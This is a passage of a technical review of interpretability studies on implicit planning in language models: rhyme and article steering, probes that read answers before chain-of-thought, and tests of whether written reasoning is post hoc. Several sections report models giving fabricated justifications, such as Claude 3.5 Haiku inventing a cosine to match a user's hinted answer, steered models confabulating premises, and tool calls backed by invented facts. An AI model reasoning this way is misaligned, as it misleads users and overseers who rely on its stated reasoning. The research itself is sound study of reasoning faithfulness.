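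Some rhymes will turn up by chance because words ending in "-ight" or "-ing" are common. Maar and colleagues estimated the chance rate as the average frequency of the other rhyme families in the regenerated words. This is a fair baseline because each family serves both as the intended rhyme and as one of the others, so a family that is common everywhere raises both the rate of intended rhymes and the chance rate.

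The intended rhyme came back more often than chance in all 23 models. Repeating the procedure on lines written under steering brought back the target rhyme at close to the unsteered rate. In Gemma3 27B, the steered and unsteered rates also matched fairly well for individual rhyme families.

Without steering, a line might favour the rhyme because of its topic. A first line ending in "light" may well be about the sky at dusk, and a second line about the same subject could end in "night" even if the model ignored rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because their first lines come from a different rhyme family. But many "-ight" words, such as "light", "night" and "bright", are also related in meaning, so the average difference between two families may reflect topic as well as sound. Using families whose words are mostly unrelated in meaning would better separate the two.

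A high regeneration rate also doesn't show how early the model began to prepare, because the last two words before the rhyme, such as "in the", may be enough to bring back "night". To measure timing, Maar and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each token of the same line and recorded where they first diverged. In larger models, the predictions diverged at more tokens but did not start to diverge much earlier than in smaller models.

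### Articles and verbs in answers

Maar and colleagues also tested the choice between "a" and "an", using pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart". For each noun, they used 13 questions to compute a steering vector and 5 to test it. Each pair also had 7 neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale". They added the vector at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, and kept the best combination of layer and position.

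Steering made the target noun more common, but when the question strongly suggested the other noun, steering brought the target back to only a fraction of its usual rate. In all 23 models, steering from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a" also made "an" less common and "a" more common, and steering the other way had the opposite effect.

However, a vector computed from "heart" questions minus "eye" questions contains everything that differs between them, which may include a signal for "a" as well as the idea of a heart. That signal could change the article without involving the planned noun, and on a neutral question the model might then choose a noun to fit the article. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions are more specific because they changed features identified by the noun and tested the direct effect separately.

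A smaller experiment by Maar and colleagues addresses this problem for verbs. They gave Gemma3 27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer that began "Now there". The correct number was always 1 or 3, and they steered each towards the other at the question mark:

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb changed to match | Number changed to match |
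|---|---|---|---|
| is 1 | are 3 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| are 3 | is 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

For the question about keys, the steered model wrote "is" 93% of the time and answered "1" 58% of the time. When Maar and colleagues instead wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The verb alone therefore could not have changed the number, so the steering vector must have carried some information about the number itself.

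That is good evidence for planning in one direction, but it rests on very few questions. Each answer had ten test questions, and if the one about keys was among them, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%. In the other direction, the vector seems to act on the verb alone, because the verb changed in over half of the cases while the number never became 3. Maar and colleagues reasonably call the experiment suggestive.

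### Universal or still emerging?

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present from 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen say that it emerges with scale, and they describe planning in Qwen3 as still nascent at 14 billion. The choice of models does not explain the disagreement, since both teams tested Qwen3 8B and 14B. Their methods differ in several ways:

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
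|---|---|---|
| What they changed | Selected transcoder features | The average difference between two sets of prompts |
| Where, in couplets | End of the first line | Last word or line break, whichever worked best |
| Where, for articles | The token just before the article | End of the question |
| Test of the line's fit | Ending supplied with the first line present and steering on | Ending supplied without the first line or steering |
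| Comparison | The model's original line | Frequency of other rhyme families |

The test of fit probably matters most. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme while the first line pulls it towards the old one, so the test could easily miss a modest contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues remove both influences, so their test can detect a weaker effect. But it also counts any fit above chance as a positive result, even if the model adapted only the last word or two.

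The teams also set different thresholds. Maar and colleagues count a model towards their universal claim if its regeneration rate beats chance and steering shifts its output. Hanna and Ameisen ask whether a model plans reliably enough to succeed at the task. A 1-billion-parameter model could meet the first standard and fail the second. Maar and colleagues note that the evidence is weaker in smaller models and consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's conclusions.

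The position of the intervention also limits the universal claim. The last word of the first line was the only position where steering worked in every model, and steering there may amount to editing the prompt. Jacopin checked every active transcoder feature at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, looking for signs of a rhyme chosen in advance. Features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. His method can detect a plan only if a feature promotes the rhyme word or words that sound like it, so he does not claim that no plan exists.

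The evidence therefore supports a fairly modest version of the universal claim, that even small models write lines that somewhat favour their rhyme. It doesn't show that they plan a whole line around a chosen word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to do when it rewrote its line to end in "habit". A useful next experiment on Qwen3 would apply the regeneration test to Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines, cutting off the last three or four words instead of one. If the new rhyme still came back more often than chance, that would show that the model had begun to prepare for it earlier than the late lookup suggests.

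Training may matter as well as size. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on their measures of planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the base versions of Qwen3 were better at "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, while the instruction-tuned versions were much better at "is". They attribute this to training data, since the noun descriptions used to test "an" resemble ordinary text, while the "is" task requires arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

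Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan backwards. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, whatever it would have written. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the next step still supplies "an", so the mistake is penalized only once. They expect reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs to create more pressure to plan, because the model would have to continue from its mistakes.

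## Does an answer readable before the reasoning determine the answer given?

About eight tokens separate a line break from its rhyme, but a model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of tokens between a question and its answer. People expect this text, called the chain of thought, to produce the answer. If the answer was in effect settled beforehand, the reasoning is post hoc, and it justifies the answer without explaining why the model gave it.

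Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, could usually predict a model's final answer with a probe on the last activation before its reasoning began. They could also change the answer by steering along the probe's direction. But they did not steer at the position they had probed, so the steering result is weaker evidence than it seems that the probed activation determines the answer.

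### Yes or no, before the first step

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes/no question. The questions ask whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement about sport is plausible, whether an action is socially acceptable, or whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of three objects.

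Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the activation at that last colon. To build it, Cox and colleagues took 500 training questions, averaged the activations for those the model went on to answer with yes, and subtracted the average for those it answered with no:

w = mean h(yes) − mean h(no)

A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and w. The probe consists of two averages, so it can memorise much less than the vocabulary-sized probes for couplets. Cox and colleagues also randomised whether A or B meant yes, so a direction that only distinguished the two letters would not have worked.

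They measured the probes by AUC, which is another name for AUROC (0.5 is guessing). These are the results for the best layer on 500 test questions, with the average effect of reasoning on the models' accuracy in the last row:

| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
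| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |
| Gain from reasoning (points) | 1.2 | −0.2 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

The probes did worst on logic, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues expected this. A model has only a fixed number of layers to work on the question before it writes its first word. If the answer takes more steps than that, the model has to complete them while writing, so a probe at the colon has no finished answer to read. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar pattern in three model families, with less post-hoc reasoning on problems that need step-by-step mathematics.

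The explanation fits the individual models less well. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning, more than any other model, yet its answers were the easiest to predict. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest AUC and was right only 62% of the time, with or without reasoning. Cox and colleagues sampled its answers with some randomness, so many of them may have been little better than guesses. A low AUC can therefore mean that the model forms its answer during the reasoning, or that the answer is partly luck.

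A high AUC is ambiguous too, because the probe may be detecting the clash between "iPhone" and "Iwo Jima", which is a property of the question. When Cox and colleagues passed w through the models' output step to see which words scored highest, they found words like "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social questions, along with a lot of gibberish. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts, such as implausibility, that determine the answer in context, and they don't claim to have found a feature that means "my answer is A".

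### Steering towards the wrong answer

For the causal test, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the opposite answer. With t₀ as the position of the colon and ℓ as the layer with the highest AUC, they applied

h(ℓ, t) ← h(ℓ, t) + αw, for every t > t₀

A positive α pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. They raised its size from 2 to 20 in steps of 2.

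Steering changed the answer in more than half of cases. The control was a random direction orthogonal to w and of the same length, with a new one drawn for each question. Steering along w was more effective than this control for all five models on all four tasks.

The comparison with the control matters more than the "more than half" figure, because any sufficiently large push disrupts a model's reasoning. A disrupted model that answers yes/no questions at random will differ from its original answers about half the time, which is why the control's flip rate levelled off at around 50%. Only a flip rate clearly above the control's at the same strength suggests that the direction carries information about the answer. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes had less effect on these larger models. Strong steering also produced many responses from which Cox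 and colleagues could not extract an answer, so they ended most tests before α reached 20.

The control used randomly chosen questions, including some that the model had originally got wrong. The model's answers to those were probably less stable, which should, if anything, have made the control look stronger. A more serious weakness is that a random direction carries hardly any content. A direction for an unrelated but meaningful concept would have been a stricter control.

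### Invented premises and non-sequiturs

The steered models also wrote reasoning for their wrong answers. Cox and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each response contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. One question stated that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament and asked whether "Ada finished first" was plausible. Steered towards yes, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote that Ada had finished above Mel, and validly concluded from this false premise that Ada had come first. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In another case, Gemma 2 2B restated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest". They call this non-entailment, because the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. They use hallucination for responses with false premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow.

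Cox and colleagues use these cases to answer two objections. One is that steering wrecks the model's reasoning. They reply that a confabulating model has to choose false premises that support the wrong answer, which it couldn't do if its reasoning had collapsed. This is convincing for the confabulated responses, but there may not be many of them. In a random sample of 200 responses used to check the judge, it had originally labeled 108 as hallucinations, 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and 5 as sound reasoning. The sample mixes weak and strong steering, and hallucination becomes more common as steering gets stronger, so hallucinations were probably a smaller share at moderate strengths. When the judge labeled the sample again, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

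The other objection is that steering with w changes the model's written reasoning, which then changes its answer. In that case, w might represent something about the reasoning that is only correlated with the answer. Cox and colleagues point to the non-entailment cases, where the text still supports the original answer but the model gives the other one. These cases show that steering can affect the answer other than through the written premises. But the confabulated cases are what we would expect if the objection were right, since a reader who believed that Ada had beaten Mel would also say that Ada came first. Steering probably changes the answer both directly and through the text.

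### The activation that stayed the same

The condition t > t₀ in the steering formula means that the activation at the colon, where the probe found the answer, never changed. Suppose a model's final choice depends on three things, each of them +1 for yes and −1 for no:

s = w_c · c + w_r · r + w_n · n

Here c is the answer held at the colon, r is the answer that the written reasoning supports, and n is the answer the model works out again from the question when it has to respond. Steering after the colon can change r and n but does not change c. If c, r and n have weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, reversing r and n moves their weighted sum s from 1 to −1. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, s moves from 1 to −0.6. The answer flips in both cases, and a probe on c does equally well in both, although the first model never uses c in its final choice.

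The experiment therefore shows that a direction found before the reasoning can change the answer when added later, but not that the model goes back to the early answer. This readout has not yet been causally tested by the standard used for couplets, which requires intervening at the place where the probe found the content.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their vector was still active when the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may come from the vector acting directly on that choice. This would explain the non-entailment cases as well as their own explanation does. The vector can't simply have favored the letter A or B, because the order of the options was random, but later layers could have converted "implausible" into the matching letter at the last moment. They take no position on whether the intervention edits an early commitment. They suggest stopping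 the steering before the final-answer phrase, which would remove the direct effect but still not intervene on the activation at the colon.

### Removing or replacing the reasoning

A different kind of test changes the text and leaves the activations alone. It goes back to Lanham and colleagues, who in *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that reliance on reasoning varied greatly from task to task. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning either with an ellipsis or with a misleading version. GPT-5 wrote the misleading versions by making small edits, so that the text implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the lowest and highest share of changed answers among the five models, in per cent:

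| Task | Reasoning removed | Misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Logic | 0–20 | 18–40 |
| Social | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 10–52 | 16–54 |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. This suggests that the models seldom needed the reasoning, but not that they relied on an answer held at the colon. The question is still in the prompt, so a model can work out the answer from it at the end, much as it can retrieve "fright" when it has to produce the rhyme.

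The results for misleading reasoning are harder to reconcile with an early decision. Probes predicted the answers to the anachronism questions almost perfectly, yet misleading text changed more than half of those answers in every model. Cox and colleagues say the model holds the early answer "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override it.

Written reasoning also strongly influenced which actions models chose. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. When forced to choose immediately, the model gave the action from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action it had originally chosen for that prompt 0.13 to 0.17. This held whether the borrowed text was the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning. Even the first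 tenth of the reasoning from another decision could therefore override whatever the model had already computed from the prompt.

### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues describe a case where an early answer seemed to shape the reasoning. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to calculate 5 × cos(23423) and round the result down, and told it the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. In the attribution graph, the 0.8 depended on the user's 4 and on the multiplication by 5, so the model had apparently worked out which cosine would produce the user's answer.

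This looks like backward planning, since a number in the middle of the response depends on the number at the end. But the 4 was in the prompt, so decoding it before the reasoning began would not be surprising. The link from the hinted answer to a particular intermediate step is the informative part. Cox and colleagues don't show such a link for an answer that the model reached by itself. Their confabulated premises resemble the invented cosine, but they arose while a vector steered the model towards the wrong answer at every token, so the vector could have produced each false premise as the model wrote it.

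A hint can also influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used mediation analysis, which separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of the reasoning written in response. Reasoning written under a hint had a significant effect on the model's prediction even when it never mentioned the hint.

### Models trained to reason

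Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI that was trained to reason before answering. The AUC for predicting its answers was above 0.9 only on anachronisms and considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering changed few answers on any task, hardly more than the control did. So on anachronisms, a direction that predicted the answer well had almost no effect when added later. Cox and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning makes such models depend more on what they write. They also say their method may not suit this model.

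The second possibility deserves some weight, because Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiments. The model's architecture sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, which calls for a different steering technique. They had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, when studying whether a model decides to call a tool, such as a weather service, or to respond without one. Just before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL.

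Their steering vector was again a difference of averages, this time between runs that ended in a tool call and runs that did not. At the greatest strength, it changed the following percentages of decisions, out of 100 for each direction:

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | When2Call | 18 | 29 |
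| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | BFCL | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A vector for an unrelated true/false distinction changed no decisions. This is a stricter control than a random direction, but the two interventions may not match exactly, because Esakkiraja and colleagues describe applying this vector during generation, whereas they also applied the tool vector to the prompt.

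Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning switched on, especially towards making a tool call. Reasoning should have made little difference if the vector mainly biased the final choice. Either the altered reasoning helped change the decision, or the vector had more effect because it acted on more tokens. The steered model often gave a pretext for the call. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't, while the steered one set the volume to 100. On When2Call, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced tool calls, and in 53 of them the model had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

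This vector changed the activations at every position in the prompt and the response, including the one where the probe had decoded the decision, so we can't tell from the flip rates how much that one activation contributed.

Other evidence on reasoning models is mixed. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* found that models trained on another model's reasoning relied heavily on their own written reasoning for analytical and commonsense problems, while instruction-tuned models and other reasoning models often used theirs to justify an answer they had already reached. This doesn't fully fit the idea that reinforcement learning makes models depend on what they write.

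A small observational study suggests that a model's final answer can also differ from an early readable one without any intervention. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is correct because the car has to be there, but 194 of 210 responses recommended walking. Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about activations, to read which answer the model was leaning towards. In five of the six runs that ended in the correct answer, the oracle still output "walk" immediately before the model committed to an answer. This was not the oracle's default, since it output "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated text. However, six runs are very few, and the oracle's success depended heavily on how Jo worded the question to it.

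### Changing only the early answer

In the missing experiment, a researcher would change the activation at the colon, leave every later position alone, and let the model write its reasoning and answer. Several 2026 experiments come close, but each differs in an important way.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* patch only the last position in the prompt, inserting an activation from the middle of a written solution. The prompt asks for the answer alone, so the model answers immediately, without first writing out reasoning that could counteract the patch.

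*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) comes closer to testing whether activations can affect the answer without going through the text. The researchers studied how a suggestion in the prompt affects a model's judgment of whether someone is in the wrong. They kept the response text fixed and swapped activations between runs with different prompts. Swapping activations at the question had the larger effect in a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, while swapping them at filler words in the response had the larger effect in a Gemma 4 model. Activations from before the response can therefore influence what comes later even when the text in between is the same. But the patch covered the whole question, and it carried someone else's suggestion, as with the hinted 4.

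Two other designs isolate the effect of the reasoning. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the activations at the reasoning tokens with those from a run without reasoning and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. As a control, it patches random other positions. A small fall would mean that the answer hardly depends on the reasoning, but the model could either have held the answer at the colon or worked it out again from the question. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steers a model's emotional state only while it reasons and leaves the final answer unsteered. Using Cox and colleagues' vector in this way would be the follow-up they propose.

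If patching the activation at the colon alone changed the answer, the researcher could repeat the patch while keeping the original reasoning text fixed. If the answer still changed, the patched activation would have to be affecting it through attention. Otherwise, the first change would have depended on the model writing different reasoning. A patch that had no effect in either version would be harder to interpret, because the model could still work out the answer from the question in the prompt.

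## During the reasoning, does an answer probe read the decision or the next word?

Answer probes are harder to interpret once a model starts writing its reasoning, because reasoning about a choice usually names the options. Suppose a model working on a puzzle writes "It could be Ben, but he was away" and later concludes "so it was Cleo". Just before each name, the activation has to contain that name, because the model is about to write it. In the conclusion, a probe that only recovers the next name will also be right about the final answer, so its score there can't show whether it has found the model's decision or the next word.

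Probes applied before the reasoning, like those of Cox and colleagues, largely avoid this problem because the model is not about to name an option. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) controls for the problem during the reasoning by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the model will name and the other to predict its final answer.

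### Two probes at one position

Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles with several candidates, one of which is correct. Every candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so the wording doesn't give the answer away. They switched off the models' built-in thinking mode and asked for written reasoning instead. Qwen3.5-4B then solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles.

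They kept only the correct responses and found the first mention of a wrong candidate in each. If the model had not yet named the correct one, they took the activation at the token just before that mention. At these positions the next name and the final answer always differ, so a probe for one can't score well by predicting the other.

The probes were small. With x as the activation and a_k as the model's own vector for candidate k, the score for that candidate is

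s_k = (Ux) · (Va_k)

U and V each reduce their input to four numbers. For Qwen3.5-4B this gives 20,480 weights, far fewer than the vocabulary-sized probes for couplets have.

The two probes need different guessing baselines, which Han and colleagues call nulls. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next name is never the right answer here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would be choosing among K − 1 candidates. Its null is therefore 1/(K − 1). The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its null:

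gap = (accuracy on next name − null) − (accuracy on final answer − null)

For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

Han and colleagues report 0.696, and the difference is presumably due to rounding. The other settings gave similar results:

| Model and task | Positions | Next name (null) | Final answer (null) | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
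| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The last row is weaker evidence because it includes positions after the first mention of the right answer. Han and colleagues used this broader set because only 61 positions on that public benchmark came before the first mention.

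The next-name probe's accuracy depended on probing immediately before a name. At random other positions in the same DecisionDepth responses, next-name accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B fell to 0.204. The gap between next-name and final-answer accuracy appeared at layer 20 of 32 as well as at the last layer. At layer 20, the probes scored 0.906 on the next name and 0.212 on the final answer.

The final answer did become readable when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the final-answer probe was at chance, with an accuracy of 0.182. Accuracy rose to 0.393 four tokens before the mention and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after it. If the activation simply held a settled decision, there would be no obvious reason for accuracy to drop once the model had written the answer.

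A weak answer signal may also be present earlier. In the first row of the table, the final-answer probe was 1.7 standard errors above guessing, below the threshold of 3 that Han and colleagues had set. Including positions after the first mention of the right candidate raised the number of positions to 883, and the probe then passed the threshold, with an accuracy of 0.232 against 0.187 for guessing. The margin over guessing was about the same in both sets, so the smaller set may just have had too few examples to pass the threshold.

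The final answer might also be hard to read simply because the model hasn't solved the puzzle yet when it first considers a wrong candidate. Llama-3.1-8B was no better than chance when it had to answer without reasoning, which suggests that it needs the written steps. DecisionDepth therefore shows that a next-name signal can be strong where the final answer is barely readable, but not that this signal explains why answer probes succeed on other tasks.

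### Planting an answer for the probe to find

A low score could also mean that the final-answer probe was insensitive. To check, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's vector to each activation at three strengths and trained the probe again:

| Model | Nothing added | 0.03 of full strength | 0.1 | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.221 | 0.249 | 0.317 | 0.975 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.867 |

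The probe could detect an added answer at 0.1 of full strength in both models. The results at 0.03 are harder to interpret. Llama's accuracy there was lower than with nothing added, so differences of two or three points are evidently within the noise.

The check is also limited to the form in which Han and colleagues planted the answer. A model could represent its choice along some other direction, which this probe might miss. On the logical-deduction puzzles, the probe failed to find the planted answer at a tenth of full strength, so its low score there is weaker evidence.

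Han and colleagues also tried larger probes, with up to 6.3 million weights, on activations from before the reasoning. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 0.300 to 0.959 as the probes got larger, but accuracy on held-out examples never exceeded 0.193, against 0.176 for guessing, so the larger probes were memorising the training examples. They did not repeat this test at the positions just before a name, where a larger probe might have found more.

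### A setting where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues then got the opposite result in a comparison whose rules they fixed before generating the data. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with its thinking mode on. One probe predicted the next option letter the model would mention within 64 tokens, and the other predicted the letter of its final answer. They tested both probes at every position in the reasoning where the two letters differed.

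These were attention probes, which use the activations from all positions so far. Such a probe learns a vector q, gives the activation h_j at each position j a weight proportional to exp(q · h_j), and classifies the weighted average. Accuracy above a baseline of always giving the most common letter was as follows, over 467 questions:

| Layer | Next letter | Final letter | Next minus final (97.5% interval) |
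|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.230 | 0.628 | −0.398 [−0.459, −0.336] |
| 31 | 0.173 | 0.576 | −0.403 [−0.467, −0.339] |

This comparison favors the final letter because it stays the same throughout a response, while the next letter keeps changing. If a single guess were chosen for each question with hindsight, it could be right about the final letter every time, but the best guess for the next letter would be right only 57.7% of the time. The difference therefore does not measure how much information the activations hold about each letter.

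Still, the final-letter probe beat the baseline by 0.402 at positions before the model had mentioned any option letter, so it was not just recovering nearby text. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't solving the questions itself.

The reversal is hard to explain because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks. On DecisionDepth, the next-name attention probes did not train reliably in either model, so no comparison was possible. On MMLU, an exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B again favoured the final letter, by 0.356 at layer 19. The same model had favoured the next name on DecisionDepth, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. One plausible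 reason is that the model can answer many MMLU questions by immediate recall, whereas it has to work out the answers in DecisionDepth.

The next-letter target isn't valid for every model. In an earlier attempt, Llama-3.1-8B went through the options from A to D and stated its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter reflected the order of the list, not a choice. In another attempt, a probe trained on shuffled next-option labels from a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.426, well above the one third expected from guessing. When a model discusses options in order, the next one is partly predictable without any information about a preference.

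### Early answers on easy questions

Attention probes had already produced some of the best evidence for early decisions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained them on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared them with two other methods. In one, forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose a letter at once. In the other, they gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer, if any, the reasoning had indicated.

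On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose as the text went on. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. They call the MMLU reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing as if undecided.

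The next-word explanation fits these results less well than it fits DecisionDepth. In one response about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. A probe that followed the next letter should have changed its prediction repeatedly. But this is a single example, and Boppana and colleagues did not train a second probe to predict the next letter.

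Their comparison of probe types also matters for causal tests. Across positions in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, the best attention probe averaged 87.98% accuracy, while a linear probe on a single activation averaged 31.85%, barely above the 28% expected by chance. The answer is therefore not available at every token, but an attention probe can read it from an earlier position that it weights heavily. Patching only the latest activation would test such a readout poorly. A researcher would have to change the activations that the probe relies on.

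### Answers that appear only at the end

On tasks that need several steps, probes often find the answer much later. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network for each layer that uses an activation to predict upcoming tokens, the length of the reasoning or the final answer. They applied these networks to 12 tasks in Qwen3-32B and in a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks.

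One task asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models count through the sequence one digit at a time. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.51 in both models, the same as guessing. After the last digit, the average rose to 0.97 in the specially trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. We would expect this jump if the model computes the answer only when it finishes counting. But the model is also about to write its conclusion at that point, so the jump could reflect either a completed calculation or preparation for the next words.

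On commonsense and knowledge questions, the probes could weakly predict the answer from the first few tokens, but less accurately than Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that this early signal reflects rough pattern-matching, not a plan for the reasoning to come. They still used it to skip unnecessary reasoning, switching the model to a direct answer when the probe was confident early on. This skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

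A probe late in the reasoning can also succeed by recovering words the model has already written, as well as those it is about to write. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would act or abstain. Their AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, little better than the 0.631 achieved from text alone, and reached 0.976 at the end. By then the model had written its explanation, so the activation may have contained a copy of that explanation.

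### Cutting and corrupting the text

Forced answers can show when the reasoning so far is enough to produce the final answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning after each sentence and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They recorded p_i, the probability of the most likely next token after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

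i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_{i−1}

Every response has a largest rise, so the size of that rise is better evidence than its existence. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise on mathematics problems was typically 4.6 times the second-largest. The boundary usually came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's reasoning, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's. These figures exclude problems that the models could solve without reasoning.

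The added phrase makes the answer the next word, so a high p_i shows what the model would write if it had to answer at that point, but the model may not have settled on that answer in its ordinary reasoning. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase may push a model to commit to an answer when it would otherwise have kept reasoning.

They also altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The table shows how often the original answer survived, in per cent:

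| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

Early numbers evidently matter more. But when Scalena and colleagues altered the early part, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later text in which to correct itself. When they altered the later part, the early reasoning stayed intact. Altering half the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the later text has little to no influence.

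Scalena and colleagues then trained attention probes to tell whether the model had no guess, a temporary guess or its final guess. Stopping the reasoning when the probe detected a final guess preserved more accuracy than stopping at a fixed fraction of the text, so the probe was not relying on position alone. In GPT-OSS 20B, stopping at the first such detection kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) likewise found that forced answers often stabilised early and that probes could save many tokens with a small loss of accuracy.

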